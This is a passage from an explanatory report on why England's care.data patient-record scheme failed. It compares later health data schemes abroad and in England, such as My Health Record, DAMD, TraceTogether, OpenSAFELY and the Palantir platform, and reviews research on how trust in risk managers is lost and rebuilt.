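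Only the first row stays the same. In Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information can still be acceptable if it serves the values of the setting better than the old one, which is why patients don't usually mind hospitals sharing records to treat them. Vezyridis and Timmons argue that care.data failed this test because it served the economy as well as patients. They see the transfer of data to the actuaries as a clash between the norms of health care and those of insurance.

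This account overlaps with Carter and colleagues', but it better explains why pseudonyms didn't reassure people. Removing a name lowers the chance that anyone will identify a patient, but it doesn't change who gets the data or who profits from it. Vezyridis and Timmons cite 2016 research by the polling company Ipsos MORI for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The research found that people wanted a clear public benefit and some form of consent before they were comfortable sharing their data, and that they did not think insurers or marketing companies should have it.

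Vezyridis and Timmons go further and argue that the state was turning patients' records into an asset for the market. Their evidence is mostly policy documents, which show what officials wanted but not why patients objected.

A harder problem for the theory is that the old Information Centre had given hospital data to companies for years with little protest, because hardly anyone knew. By Nissenbaum's standard those releases broke the norms at the time. The theory can explain why people were angry when they found out, but that anger depended on someone telling them about the releases.

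### The doctors and the press

*Media content analysis of general practitioners' reactions to care.data* (Ford, Kazempour and colleagues, 2020) covers 162 articles from 2013 and 2014 that were written by or for doctors, or quoted them. Early on, many GPs supported the scheme, and the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners helped NHS England publicise it. Doctors then became increasingly worried that patients couldn't make an informed choice, that practices could face legal action, that companies might buy the data, and that patients would stop confiding in them.

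In *Pulse*'s February 2014 survey, only 19% of GPs agreed with the opt-out model, while 75% wanted patients to opt in. In July, a BMA conference voted that care.data should not continue in its existing form.

Ford and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the doctors drove the failure or followed the public. The timing suggests the doctors were at least ahead of most of the public. Privacy campaigners founded the group medConfidential in January 2013 to oppose the plans. By September, practices were considering a boycott, and Childs and McLeod note that GPs' concerns began to appear in the professional press that month. The national uproar came the following January and February. NHS England announced the pause after meeting the BMA, and in its statement it named the BMA, the Royal College and the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England as groups whose concerns it had to meet.

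GPs had unusual influence because they held the data and patients would ask them about the scheme. NHS England was relying on people's trust in their own doctors, but some GPs were telling newspapers that they wouldn't let the government have their own medical records. In an earlier *Pulse* survey, about 40% of GPs said they would opt out themselves.

Newspapers carried these objections to people who had never seen the leaflet, and they uncovered the story about the actuaries. They also quoted alarming claims, such as a hospital data expert's warning that insurers could identify patients within a couple of hours. But the GPs who appeared in the press weren't necessarily typical. Ford and colleagues left out social media and readers' comments, so their study can't show how far the coverage changed anyone's mind.

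### Was it only bad communication?

NHS England (2014) gave a simpler explanation when it announced the pause. It said patients needed "more time to learn", so it would extend the publicity campaign by six months. There was good evidence that communication had failed. Of 1,400 members of the public surveyed, 45% did not understand the scheme, and 80% of 600 GPs surveyed felt they didn't know enough about it.

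Caldicott's team held eight focus groups and surveyed over 400 patients and service users online. They found broad support for using data to run the health and care system when the benefits were clearly explained, although people wanted the data anonymised wherever possible. In the speech *Rebuilding public trust for the use of data*, Caldicott said that people who can see a public benefit will usually support the use of their information, but also expect to be told about it and given a choice. Ford and colleagues cite reviews that found high but conditional support for sharing records.

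These findings make it unlikely that the English public simply objected to medical research on their records, but they don't show that a better leaflet would have saved care.data. Focus groups give people information and also listen to their opinions, and either could make them more favourable. Information may also lower support. A GP in Lancashire told *Pulse* that most patients were willing at first because they thought emergency doctors would see their records. Many changed their minds once the practice explained that non-medical people might see them and that drug companies might use them. This is one doctor's account, and patients may have picked up the doctor's own doubts.

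The written objections were mostly about the scheme itself. Sterckx and colleagues read 201 comments on NHS England's care.data website, along with comments from 85 people on two *Guardian* articles, and sorted the complaints into seven kinds. One was a lack of transparency, which a better campaign could have addressed. Others included commercial use, the opt-out model, damage to trust in GPs, and uses of data that conflicted with a person's moral values. The commenters were volunteers and the complaints of each kind were not counted, so the study shows the range of objections but not how common each was among the public.

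NHS England could not have written a full and honest leaflet in January 2014 without admitting that nobody yet knew who would get the data. Childs and McLeod found that the code of practice for handling the data did not yet exist when the scheme was first paused. Officials had approved releasing GP data to the HSCIC only for planning and buying services, and they still had to decide which researchers could have it and under what controls. Parliament didn't restrict the purposes until May.

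Poor communication explains why so many people heard about care.data late and from its critics, but not why doctors who had helped write the publicity turned against the scheme, or why the HSCIC took over a year to start acting on patients' objections. NHS England never got to test its view that communication was the problem, because its trials of new ways to inform patients were repeatedly delayed and it closed the scheme before any data had been collected.

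## What later health data schemes changed and how they fared

Other countries had health data schemes, some older than care.data, and England tried again in 2021. Together, these schemes differed from care.data on most of the points its critics had raised, but they don't isolate the effect of any one difference.

### England's second attempt

On 12 May 2021 NHS Digital, formerly the HSCIC, formally notified GPs of a scheme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR). NHS Digital would collect pseudonymised records of every patient who had not opted out, starting on 1 July according to the trade news site Digital Health. An article in the *British Journal of General Practice*, *Is enough being done to inform patients about plans to use data*, noted that academic and commercial third parties would be able to use the data, and that NHS Digital could re-identify patients in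 some circumstances. Patients had until 23 June to object, six weeks after GPs were notified. For care.data, GPs had been given eight weeks to tell patients.

GPs also lost the power to approve releases of their practice's data. UK Biobank, a large research project that uses such records, called the older arrangements "inefficient and ineffective" and welcomed an automatic system.

The BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners called for a delay, and NHS Digital moved the start to 1 September to give itself time to talk to patients, doctors and charities. The consumer group Which? (2021) found that 40% of people who had not heard of the scheme wanted to opt out once they knew about it, though far fewer would probably have filled in a form.

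In July the health minister Jo Churchill wrote to GPs that no collection would begin until the government had met four conditions, which the National Data Guardian listed:

- Patients could opt out or back in at any time, and NHS Digital would delete data it had already uploaded.
- Approved researchers would work on the data inside a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system that the records never leave.
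- A publicity campaign had made more people aware of the scheme.
- The NHS had cleared its backlog of opt-outs.

Only one of the four is about publicity, so this time the government had accepted that the scheme itself needed changing. Churchill's letter also removed the September opt-out deadline and gave no new start date, according to a copy of the page that NHS Digital published.

It is hard to say how many people objected to this particular scheme, because any opt-out total from the summer of 2021 includes many people who had already opted out. Full Fact's *What's happening with your NHS data?* puts the number of national data opt-outs, the successor to the type 2 objection, at just under 1.7 million on 1 May 2021, before GPs received the notice. There were about 1.26 million type 2 objections when care.data closed.

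### One in ten Australians left, and the scheme went ahead

Australia's My Health Record is an online record that a patient's doctors, hospitals and pharmacists can share. It began in 2012 as an opt-in scheme, and by August 2018 only 24% of Australians had joined. The Australian Medical Association told a Senate inquiry that an opt-in scheme was very unlikely ever to achieve high participation, according to the inquiry's report. The government switched to opt-out in July 2018.

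Privacy fears and complaints about how hard it was to opt out led the government to extend the deadline to 31 January 2019 (The New Daily, 2019). Parliament also amended the law to stop police from getting records without a court order and, according to Healthcare IT News' *More than 2.5M Australians opt out of MHR system*, to let people permanently delete their records.

In the end, 2,517,921 of the 25,459,544 eligible people opted out, according to iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*. That is 9.9%, at least twice the rate for care.data. A health department official told senators that the minister had wanted 90% participation and said, "That's pretty much where we've landed."

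SBS's *My Health opt-outs jump to 2.5 million* reported that about 1.4 million of these people left during the extension. Without them, the opt-out rate would have been about 4.4%, within the range for care.data. Some of them would no doubt have left before the earlier deadline if it had stood, but an opt-out rate evidently depends a great deal on how long people have to opt out.

About two-thirds of Australians ended up with a record without choosing either way, since 24% joined under opt-in and 10% left under opt-out.

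### Data that outgrew its purpose

Denmark's trouble came from a database that doctors liked, the Danish General Practice Database (DAMD), which a few GPs built around 2005. Every day, software on each GP's computer copied coded information from patients' records and sent back charts showing, for example, which diabetic patients had missed their annual check. A GP who later helped lead the opposition remembered it as "a fantastic overview".

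*Dangers of the digital fit* (Wadmann and Hoeyer, 2018) draws on interviews with 15 people involved in the dispute to trace how other uses accumulated. From 2010 the regional health authorities, which helped to pay for the system, required every GP to install the software. Researchers ran about 80 projects on anonymised data. Patients could read their records on a public website, where a faulty translation of codes listed some cases of mental strain as pyromania. By 2013 the government hoped health data would drive economic growth. DAK-E, the unit that ran the database, refused requests from the regions and the health ministry's institute, so several of these uses never happened, but they still alarmed GPs.

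The legal problem predated these events. Danish law allowed health bodies to collect identifiable records without consent only for a limited group of patients and only in a database approved by the authorities. Statens Serum Institut's *Udredning vedr. ansøgninger om godkendelse af DAMD som klinisk kvalitetsdatabase* (2014), the official inquiry, shows that the health authority approved a database for diabetes in March 2007 and told the applicants that each further group of patients would need its own approval. Within three weeks DAK-E had told the authority that the software collected diagnoses, prescriptions and test results from all patient contacts. Officials decided that the full database fell under data protection law, which another ministry handled, and the collection continued for seven years. In its paper *Dansk AlmenMedicinsk Database*, DAK-E maintained that it had consulted the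 authorities throughout and believed it had the necessary permissions.

The conflict broke out in 2013, when the regions demanded performance data on individual GPs during contract negotiations and the national government prepared a law that would fine GPs who didn't report. A small group of GPs looked into what the software was sending and reported DAK-E and a regional government to the police. Two of them and about 70 colleagues uninstalled the software the day before the law took effect. The press took up the story, and about 20,000 people, only 0.35% of the population, asked to opt out. In the autumn of 2014, the authorities concluded that the collection was probably illegal and suspended it.

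A fight over deleting the data followed. The National Archives wanted to keep the database, and EDRi's *Denmark plans to preserve illegally collected medical data* (2015) describes a plan to lock it away for up to 230 years. The culture minister then gave way. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af arkivloven* (2015), a Danish parliamentary committee report, the minister argued that patients' trust in the health service outweighed the records' historical value, and the region holding them could delete them. Denmark lost a resource that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had ranked among the best of its kind, according to Science|Business' *OECD urges Denmark to get its primary care database back online*. In 2017, GPs and the regions agreed on a limited restart, with selected data for selected purposes.

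Wadmann and Hoeyer think the software's convenience was part of the problem. New uses required no extra work from GPs, so nobody had to ask them, and disagreements that could have come up one at a time emerged all at once. Their explanation of the GPs' surprise is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that the surprise closed the database, since the GPs were also fighting over their contracts and the data collection was unlawful regardless of how anyone felt about it.

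England had a similar dispute in 2025 over Foresight, a generative AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people. The UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* suggested that Foresight could find chances to intervene early and save lives. The data stayed inside NHS England's secure environment, so Foresight met the 2021 condition about where researchers could work.

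That didn't satisfy the joint IT committee of the BMA and the Royal College. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that the committee had not known that GP data collected for Covid-19 research was training the model. The committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England told Pulse that it would pause the project while its own data protection officer reviewed it. In July 2026, more than a year later, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still listed the project as paused.

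Secure storage limits who can see the data, but the doctors were complaining about its purpose and whether anyone had told them. Kamila Hawthorne, the Royal College's chair, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The project's defenders could reply that Foresight was meant to predict health after the pandemic, so it was arguably Covid research. The dispute shows how doctors' representatives saw the matter, but very little about what patients thought.

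### Too many doors

The Dutch scheme, which had no commercial buyers, was an exchange that let health professionals anywhere in the country look up a patient's records. It cost 300 million euros over 14 years of planning, according to a Radio Netherlands report reposted by Dissent (2011) in *Dutch Senate rejects electronic patients' records*. By 2011 almost 60% of health professionals had joined. IAPP (2011), an association of privacy professionals, reported that about 8.5 million people had records in it.

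The Dutch government wanted to make its electronic health record exchange compulsory, with fines of 33,500 euros for providers who refused to connect. Digital Health's *Dutch EHR plans put on hold* (2010) reported that the Senate halted this plan in July 2010 and left the exchange voluntary until Parliament settled the law. The Senate unanimously rejected the bill on 5 April 2011.

The official record, Eerste Kamer's *Stemmingen* (2011), gives two parties' reasons. The Christian Democrat Hans Franken said the system had one door at the front and a thousand at the back, since any registered health professional could get in. He also objected that it took information from a GP's files without giving the GP a say, which clashed with the duty of confidentiality. The Socialist senator Tineke Slagter-Roukema added that ministers could later extend the system by decree. Franken's party liked the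 technology and wanted to keep it, but thought the plan was too ambitious and that trust was missing.

The rejection also removed some protections. The Dutch government pointed out in a letter to Parliament that the bill's rules on access, security, supervision and patients' rights were lost with it, for regional exchanges as well as the national one. But a Labour senator noted that the existing law requiring a patient's explicit consent in advance now applied. Health insurers and others pushed almost at once for a private relaunch, which angered campaigners such as Privacy First (*Private go-ahead nationwide SPD nears critical moment*). An association of care providers took over the exchange and ran it with patients' explicit consent, which the original scheme had never had to obtain.

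### A promise that the law did not back

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to trace the contacts of people with Covid-19. The phone app, and later also a token, recorded which other users a person had been near. According to MIT Technology Review's *Singapore's police now have access to contact tracing data*, the government's stated policy was that the data would "only be used solely for the purpose of contact tracing".

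On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021), answering as minister of state for home affairs, said they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for an investigation. The government rewrote the privacy policy the same day. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, admitted to Parliament that he had not considered the Code when he gave his earlier assurances. The opposition leader, Singh, said some Singaporeans found it hard to believe that nobody in such an efficient government had thought of the Code.

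The government tried to repair the damage quickly. MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement now on the digital ministry's site, admitted the error on 8 January. On 1 February, ministers introduced an urgent bill to restrict police use of the data to serious crimes, as described in MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The police therefore kept access that the original promise had ruled out, for seven categories of crime according to Must Share News' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*.

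The take-up figures don't show whether the broken promise lost the government public permission. Take-up rose from about 50% in early December to 70% on 21 December, by Singh's account, and Mothership (2021) gives 78% for early January, but almost all of those people had joined before they knew the promise was broken. The government had also just made participation compulsory, so high take-up would not have shown approval in any case. CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* warned of damage to trust but did not measure it. A firmer conclusion is that a minister's promise, which care.data's opt-out also rested on, is reliable only if no law can override it.

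### Objecting to the supplier

In 2023 NHS England hired Palantir, an American data company, to run the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across the health service. The contract was worth up to £330 million over seven years. Much of the hostility is about the company. Critics dislike its founders' views and fear that the NHS will become unable to do without it (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). MPs and medics also dispute whether the platform works well enough to be worth the money (Marsden, 2026, *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*).

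The contract let the government leave in early 2027, and in June 2026 the government was reviewing the deal under pressure to do so, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). A month later the House of Commons health committee urged ministers to find an alternative in the "interest of public confidence", as Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* reported. On 16 November the health minister James Frith instead extended the contract by two years, to March 2029, and called this "a bridge, not the destination". The search for a new supplier will start in the second half of 2027. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid.

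Campaigners read the decision in opposite ways, and both readings are fair. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated an end date, while Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, wrote for the campaign group Foxglove that ministers could have ended the deal but chose to pay for two more years. An independent review led by Imperial College London will deliver its final report in 2029, when the contract is already due to end.

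### A scheme that kept permission

OpenSAFELY began in 2020, when Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine wanted to know who was most likely to die of Covid-19. Their first large study covered 17 million patients. Like Foresight's developers, they used GP records from across England under emergency pandemic rules, without asking the patients.

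They left the records in the data centres of the companies that supply GPs' software. A researcher writes an analysis using made-up data, and the platform runs it on the real records. Staff check the resulting tables for anything that could identify a patient before releasing them. The researcher never sees the real records. The platform publishes the code and a log of every analysis, so outsiders can check what the data has been used for.

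The BMA and the Royal College supported OpenSAFELY. In 2021, citizens' juries, small groups of the public who hear evidence before giving a verdict, considered three pandemic data schemes and judged OpenSAFELY the most transparent and trustworthy. Their verdict is better evidence of public trust than a lack of protest, since most people have never heard of OpenSAFELY. But jurors hear far more about a scheme than a patient normally would.

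The design fits what some of care.data's objectors had asked for. In *Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare*, Vezyridis and Timmons studied nine people who had opted out of the scheme or campaigned against it. The nine mostly supported research on patient records but wanted a say in who used the records and for whose benefit. One said "at some point I might opt back in". The researchers recruited them partly through a care.data hashtag, and they were mostly older and well educated, so their views may not represent those of other objectors.

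### Which differences mattered

| Scheme | Consent and notice | Who else could get at the data | Doctors | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPDPR, England | Opt-out, six weeks | Researchers, companies | Representatives objected | National Data Guardian | Deferred twice, then held until it met conditions |
| My Health Record, Australia | Opt-out, over six months | Police, with a court order | Main association in favour | Senate inquiry | 9.9% left, scheme went ahead |
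| DAMD, Denmark | None | Researchers; regions asked | Some GPs revolted | Health authority, which approved only part | 0.35% left, database closed |
| Dutch exchange | Opt-out | Any registered health professional | Almost 60% of professionals had joined | Senate | Bill rejected, later private relaunch |
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Became compulsory | Police | No clear role | Question in Parliament | Continued under a narrower law |
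| Foresight, England | None | University researchers, inside the NHS system | Representatives objected | NHS England's own officer | Paused |
| Federated Data Platform, England | None specific to it | Palantir supplies the software | Some objected | Two parliamentary committees | Continues to 2029 |
| OpenSAFELY, England | None | Nobody receives records | Representatives in favour | Public log of every analysis | Continues |

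The number of objectors didn't decide these outcomes. Australia went ahead with My Health Record after a tenth of its population opted out, while Denmark closed a database that one person in 280 had asked to leave. My Health Record also shows that an opt-out scheme can survive.

Doctors' attitudes fit the results better. In England and Denmark, schemes stopped after organised doctors turned against them, while the two schemes that doctors' organisations supported, Australia's and OpenSAFELY, kept going. The Federated Data Platform is the exception, because it has continued despite opposition from doctors. One likely reason is that its critics can't withhold the data, whereas GPs hold their patients' records and can uninstall software or opt patients out. But doctors may object to the same schemes that patients would dislike, in which case their opposition is an early warning and not a cause.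 Eight schemes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The evidence can't isolate the effect of notifying patients, because the schemes that gave little warning also had unclear purposes or unpopular users. It also can't show how often badly designed schemes succeed, because most of these cases are famous for going wrong. A database that grew as DAMD did but that nobody checked would not be on the list.

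OpenSAFELY and Foresight are the closest comparison. Both used GP records from across England, kept them in a secure place, and did not ask patients for permission. But OpenSAFELY ran specific studies whose purposes anyone could look up, while Foresight's developers trained a general predictive model on the data, and the doctors' committee learned about it afterwards. Secure storage therefore seems insufficient on its own, though it is unclear whether the doctors would have accepted Foresight if NHS England had asked them first.

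## Why trust usually falls faster than it rises

In 2021, five years after it closed care.data, the NHS tried again to collect GP records, and doctors' organisations objected within weeks. The psychologist Paul Slovic had argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that people generally build trust slowly and can lose it after a single mistake. *Trust asymmetry* is the claim that bad events lower trust more than good events of similar size raise it. Slovic used it to explain why the public and experts fight over hazardous technologies. On this view, the fights come largely from distrust of the people who manage the risks, not from public ignorance or irrationality.

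### Forty-five pieces of news about a nuclear plant

In April 1992 Slovic's team gave 103 students 45 made-up news items about a nuclear power plant in their community. Of these, 26 were good, such as careful training of employees, and 19 were bad, such as delayed safety inspections. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. They rated each item as though it were the only news they had heard, according to the archived description of the data, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998).

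Slovic originally reported only how many students gave each item the most extreme rating. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalyzed the data by averaging all the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. The average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good item raised it by 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect of good news.

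Some news items affected trust far more than others. Among the good items, a local board's authority to close the plant raised trust most, and the plant's donations to local charities raised it least. Falsified records did the most damage. A serious accident that the staff brought under control was one of the least damaging bad items, so these students apparently minded dishonesty more than danger.

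The experiment measured how students thought they would react to imaginary news, which may differ from how they would react to real news. It also used a technology that many people already disliked, which turned out to matter a lot.

### Slovic's four reasons

Slovic's first reason was that bad events are easier to see than good ones. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day and journalists can report it, but a plant that runs safely for a year gives them nothing to write about. Slovic asked how many positive events one should count for a single day of safe operation.

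Bad events also weigh more than good ones when people do notice them, as the ratings suggested. Psychologists have found the same tendency to give more weight to bad information than to good, called *negativity bias*, in how people learn, pay attention and judge each other.

Sources of bad news also seem more credible. In an experiment that Eiser and White describe, Siegrist and Cvetkovich told people either that a food colouring was safe or that it was harmful, and people were more inclined to trust the message that it was harmful. A company that says its product is safe has an obvious reason to do so.

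Finally, distrust keeps itself going. People who distrust a plant's managers are unlikely to take the public tour or go to a meeting, so they miss the good-quality contact that the Portuguese mining survey linked to higher trust. Their existing distrust also shapes how they interpret new events.

### Signal value

Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the public's reaction to an accident depends less on the number of deaths than on the accident's *signal value*, meaning how strongly it suggests that a risk is larger or less understood than people had thought. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains and know they sometimes crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody has the technology under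 control.

An event can have high signal value without hurting anyone. If a company's managers resign for reasons of conscience, people may conclude that those who stayed are hiding something. If scientists argue in public over a study, people may conclude that the experts don't understand the hazard. Reassurance can also backfire. When regulators point out that a chemical in the water is much less dangerous than other things people put up with, residents may decide that the regulators don't care about them.

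### How a small event has large effects

These examples come from Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Slovic was one of the colleagues. They wanted to explain why an event that experts consider minor can have enormous consequences, and they broke the process down roughly as follows:

1. An accident happens, or somebody discovers pollution or harm.
2. Scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on the information. Each of them leaves some things out, stresses others and adds an interpretation. Kasperson and colleagues call them *amplification stations*, by analogy with a stereo.
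3. People decide what the event means, using rules of thumb, their own values and the opinions of the groups they belong to.
4. They act on it. They might stop buying a product, protest, or demand new rules.
5. These reactions have effects of their own, such as lost sales, higher insurance costs or distrust of regulators. Other people notice those effects and react in turn.

Information about a technology is more likely to cause alarm if it is plentiful, disputed by experts, dramatic, or tied to strong symbols such as a mushroom cloud. Balanced coverage may not help, because calming people is harder than frightening them.

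In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Reports during the accident warned that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation that escaped was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and increased public opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are by far the riskiest phases of running one. The accident harmed companies that had nothing to do with it, just as a contaminated Swiss cheese harmed rival cheesemakers by putting customers off the whole variety.

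The same process can make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues cited smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The distortion can also begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public feared contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency focused on those, although it knew that people were also breathing in the chemical from leaded petrol.

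Conventional risk analysis counts deaths, injuries and damage, but leaves out harms such as the loss of confidence in institutions. Kasperson and colleagues therefore thought a strong public reaction could correct an estimate that was too low, and they didn't use "amplification" to mean overreaction.

Their framework helps explain events afterward, but it doesn't predict which ones will escalate into public controversies. They called it "fledgling" themselves, and a later review, *The social amplification of risk framework*, found that researchers still used it widely but did not understand well how trust is created and destroyed. Some effects of amplification fade. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified (GM) food, in which public concern about the risks rose and fell with media coverage, but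 people's opinion of the benefits stayed low for at least a year.

### A worked example

A simple model illustrates how the asymmetry would affect trust over time, though nobody has measured the numbers in it.

Suppose that trust runs from 0 to 1 and that an industry starts at 0.60. A bad event removes 20% of its trust, which leaves 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Each good event then closes 2% of the remaining gap between the industry's trust and 1. The gap is now 0.52, so the first good event adds 0.0104. After *n* good events, trust is:

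1 − 0.52 × 0.98ⁿ

This gives 0.592 after 12 good events and just over 0.600 after 13. The industry therefore needs 13 good events to make up for one bad one, or 26 if the public notices only half of them.

If there is one bad event for every 13 good ones, trust keeps moving between 0.48 and 0.60. If there is one for every six, trust would eventually recover to only about 0.39 each time. An industry could do the right thing six times out of seven and still have most of the public against it.

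The starting point also makes a large difference:

| Trust before the bad event | Trust after it | Good events needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 51 |

The evidence below suggests that a bad event doesn't remove the same share of trust from every industry. If it did, the most trusted industry would take longest to recover, because it would lose the most trust and gain less from each good event.

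In the model, the bad event also has over 11 times the effect of the first good event, compared with one and a half times in the students' ratings in the experiment. If the real ratio is anywhere near 13 to 1, most of the difference must come from something the students were not exposed to, such as a press that reports accidents and ignores uneventful days.

### People who had already made up their minds

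Slovic's results have two possible explanations. Bad news may affect trust more than good news does, or the students may have already disliked nuclear power and given more weight to news that fit that view, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*.

*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about GM food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall, as in Slovic's study. But people with clear opinions for or against GM food interpreted the news to fit those opinions, and most of the asymmetry arose because more people were against it. The asymmetry remained among people in the middle, so bad news does seem to weigh more for people who are undecided.

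Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found something similar in two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people found bad news more informative than good news.

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster provided a test with real news. Eiser and two colleagues happened to have surveyed people living about 16 km from a British nuclear plant shortly before the accident, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, also found more dread of nuclear power just after the accident than just before it, though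 in a small sample. It is striking that such a severe accident changed the first group's attitudes so little.

This makes the last row of the table look doubtful. Because people make excuses for a highly trusted industry, it probably loses a smaller share of its trust than a distrusted one.

### The kind of industry and the kind of news

The asymmetry also depends on the industry. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, compared nuclear power with pharmaceuticals, which people view less negatively. For drug companies, good policies raised trust more than bad policies lowered it.

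White and Eiser also suspected that people learn more from a policy, which covers many occasions, than from a single event. They sorted Slovic's 45 items into policies and events, and then ran a new study with items written for the purpose. These are the average changes in trust in nuclear managers, ignoring whether trust went up or down:

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data, events (scale of 7) | 2.50 | 5.10 |
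| Slovic's data, policies (scale of 7) | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New study, events (scale of 3) | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New study, policies (scale of 3) | 1.69 | 1.68 |

Bad events had about twice the effect of good events in both studies. For policies, the gap between good and bad was small in Slovic's data and disappeared in the new study, although only 36 people seem to have rated the nuclear items there. Eiser and White advise managers who want trust to announce a policy that will constrain what they do, since a good deed counts for little. Slovic's top item fits this advice, because a local board that can close the plant limits the managers every day.

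### Mistakes that raise trust

Some mistakes don't reduce trust in an organisation. White and Eiser asked 64 people to rate eight events at a nuclear plant. In some, managers correctly spotted a danger or correctly decided there was none. In others, they missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Each outcome had two versions, one in which the managers were open with the public and one in which they weren't.

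People cared more about whether the managers had been cautious and open than whether they had been right, which made no significant difference overall. Trust rose more when managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty than when they openly dealt with a real danger. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a real danger and hid it. It fell much less when they admitted ignoring signs of the corrosion that had led to a toxic leak.

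White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, combined seven studies by two research teams and found support for three influences on trust: competence at telling safe situations from dangerous ones, caution when in doubt, and openness. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses and also found that open communication about risks at work was important for trust. Their other results were consistent with the asymmetry between losing and gaining trust.

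The participants saw each mistake once, but people would presumably tire of a plant that raised a false alarm every month. Other experiments address whether an apology can win back trust after a hidden mistake.

### Trust and confidence

A patient might believe that a surgeon is skilled but recommends operations for the money, or that the surgeon is kind but clumsy. In everyday English, people use "trust" for judgements of both skill and motives. The psychologists Earle and Siegrist use *trust* only for the belief that another party has good intentions and shares one's values, and *confidence* for the expectation, based on past performance, that things will go as they should.

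Trust and confidence can both lead people to cooperate, which gives the *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* its name. According to the model, the link between trust and how risky something seems depends mainly on how morally important people think the issue is and how much they feel they know about it.

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested whether judgements of motives and competence have separate effects. They asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as rock climbing, using advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's errors were typically four times as large as the other's. The researchers also told each student that one adviser shared their values on matters such as money and the environment and the other held opposite views.

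The students relied more on the accurate adviser and more on the adviser who shared their values, and neither effect depended on the other. The preference for accuracy was fairly weak. Even after seeing the right answer 16 times, the students averaged about 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 meant relying on both advisers equally and 1 meant relying only on the more accurate one.

This distinction helps explain why a cover-up damages trust so much more than an accident does. People can weigh an accident, as evidence about performance, against years without one. But a cover-up is evidence about intentions, and a good safety record can't offset it because people now have to wonder whether the record is true. Falsified records were the worst news in Slovic's experiment, and integrity also mattered more than competence in the Portuguese mining survey.

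Trust and confidence are harder to separate outside a laboratory, because a company that keeps having accidents will eventually look as if it doesn't care. Siegrist (2010) discussed the difficulty researchers have in telling them apart in *Trust and Confidence*.

### When to expect the asymmetry

These studies support a narrower claim than Slovic's. Trust falls faster than it rises when people hear about a specific incident, when they are undecided or already suspicious, and above all when managers have hidden a danger. This may not hold when the news is about a lasting policy, people already think well of the industry, or the mistake was being too careful.

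There is better evidence on how people react to a single piece of news than on how their trust changes over years. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, points out that most research on trust and risk relies on surveys, which, like the mining surveys, have trouble showing causes. If a single mistake destroyed trust for good, hardly any institution would still be trusted. Eiser and White note that trust in public institutions fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1970s but then levelled off, and for some institutions it rose. Australians' trust in mining also rose between 2014 and 2024.

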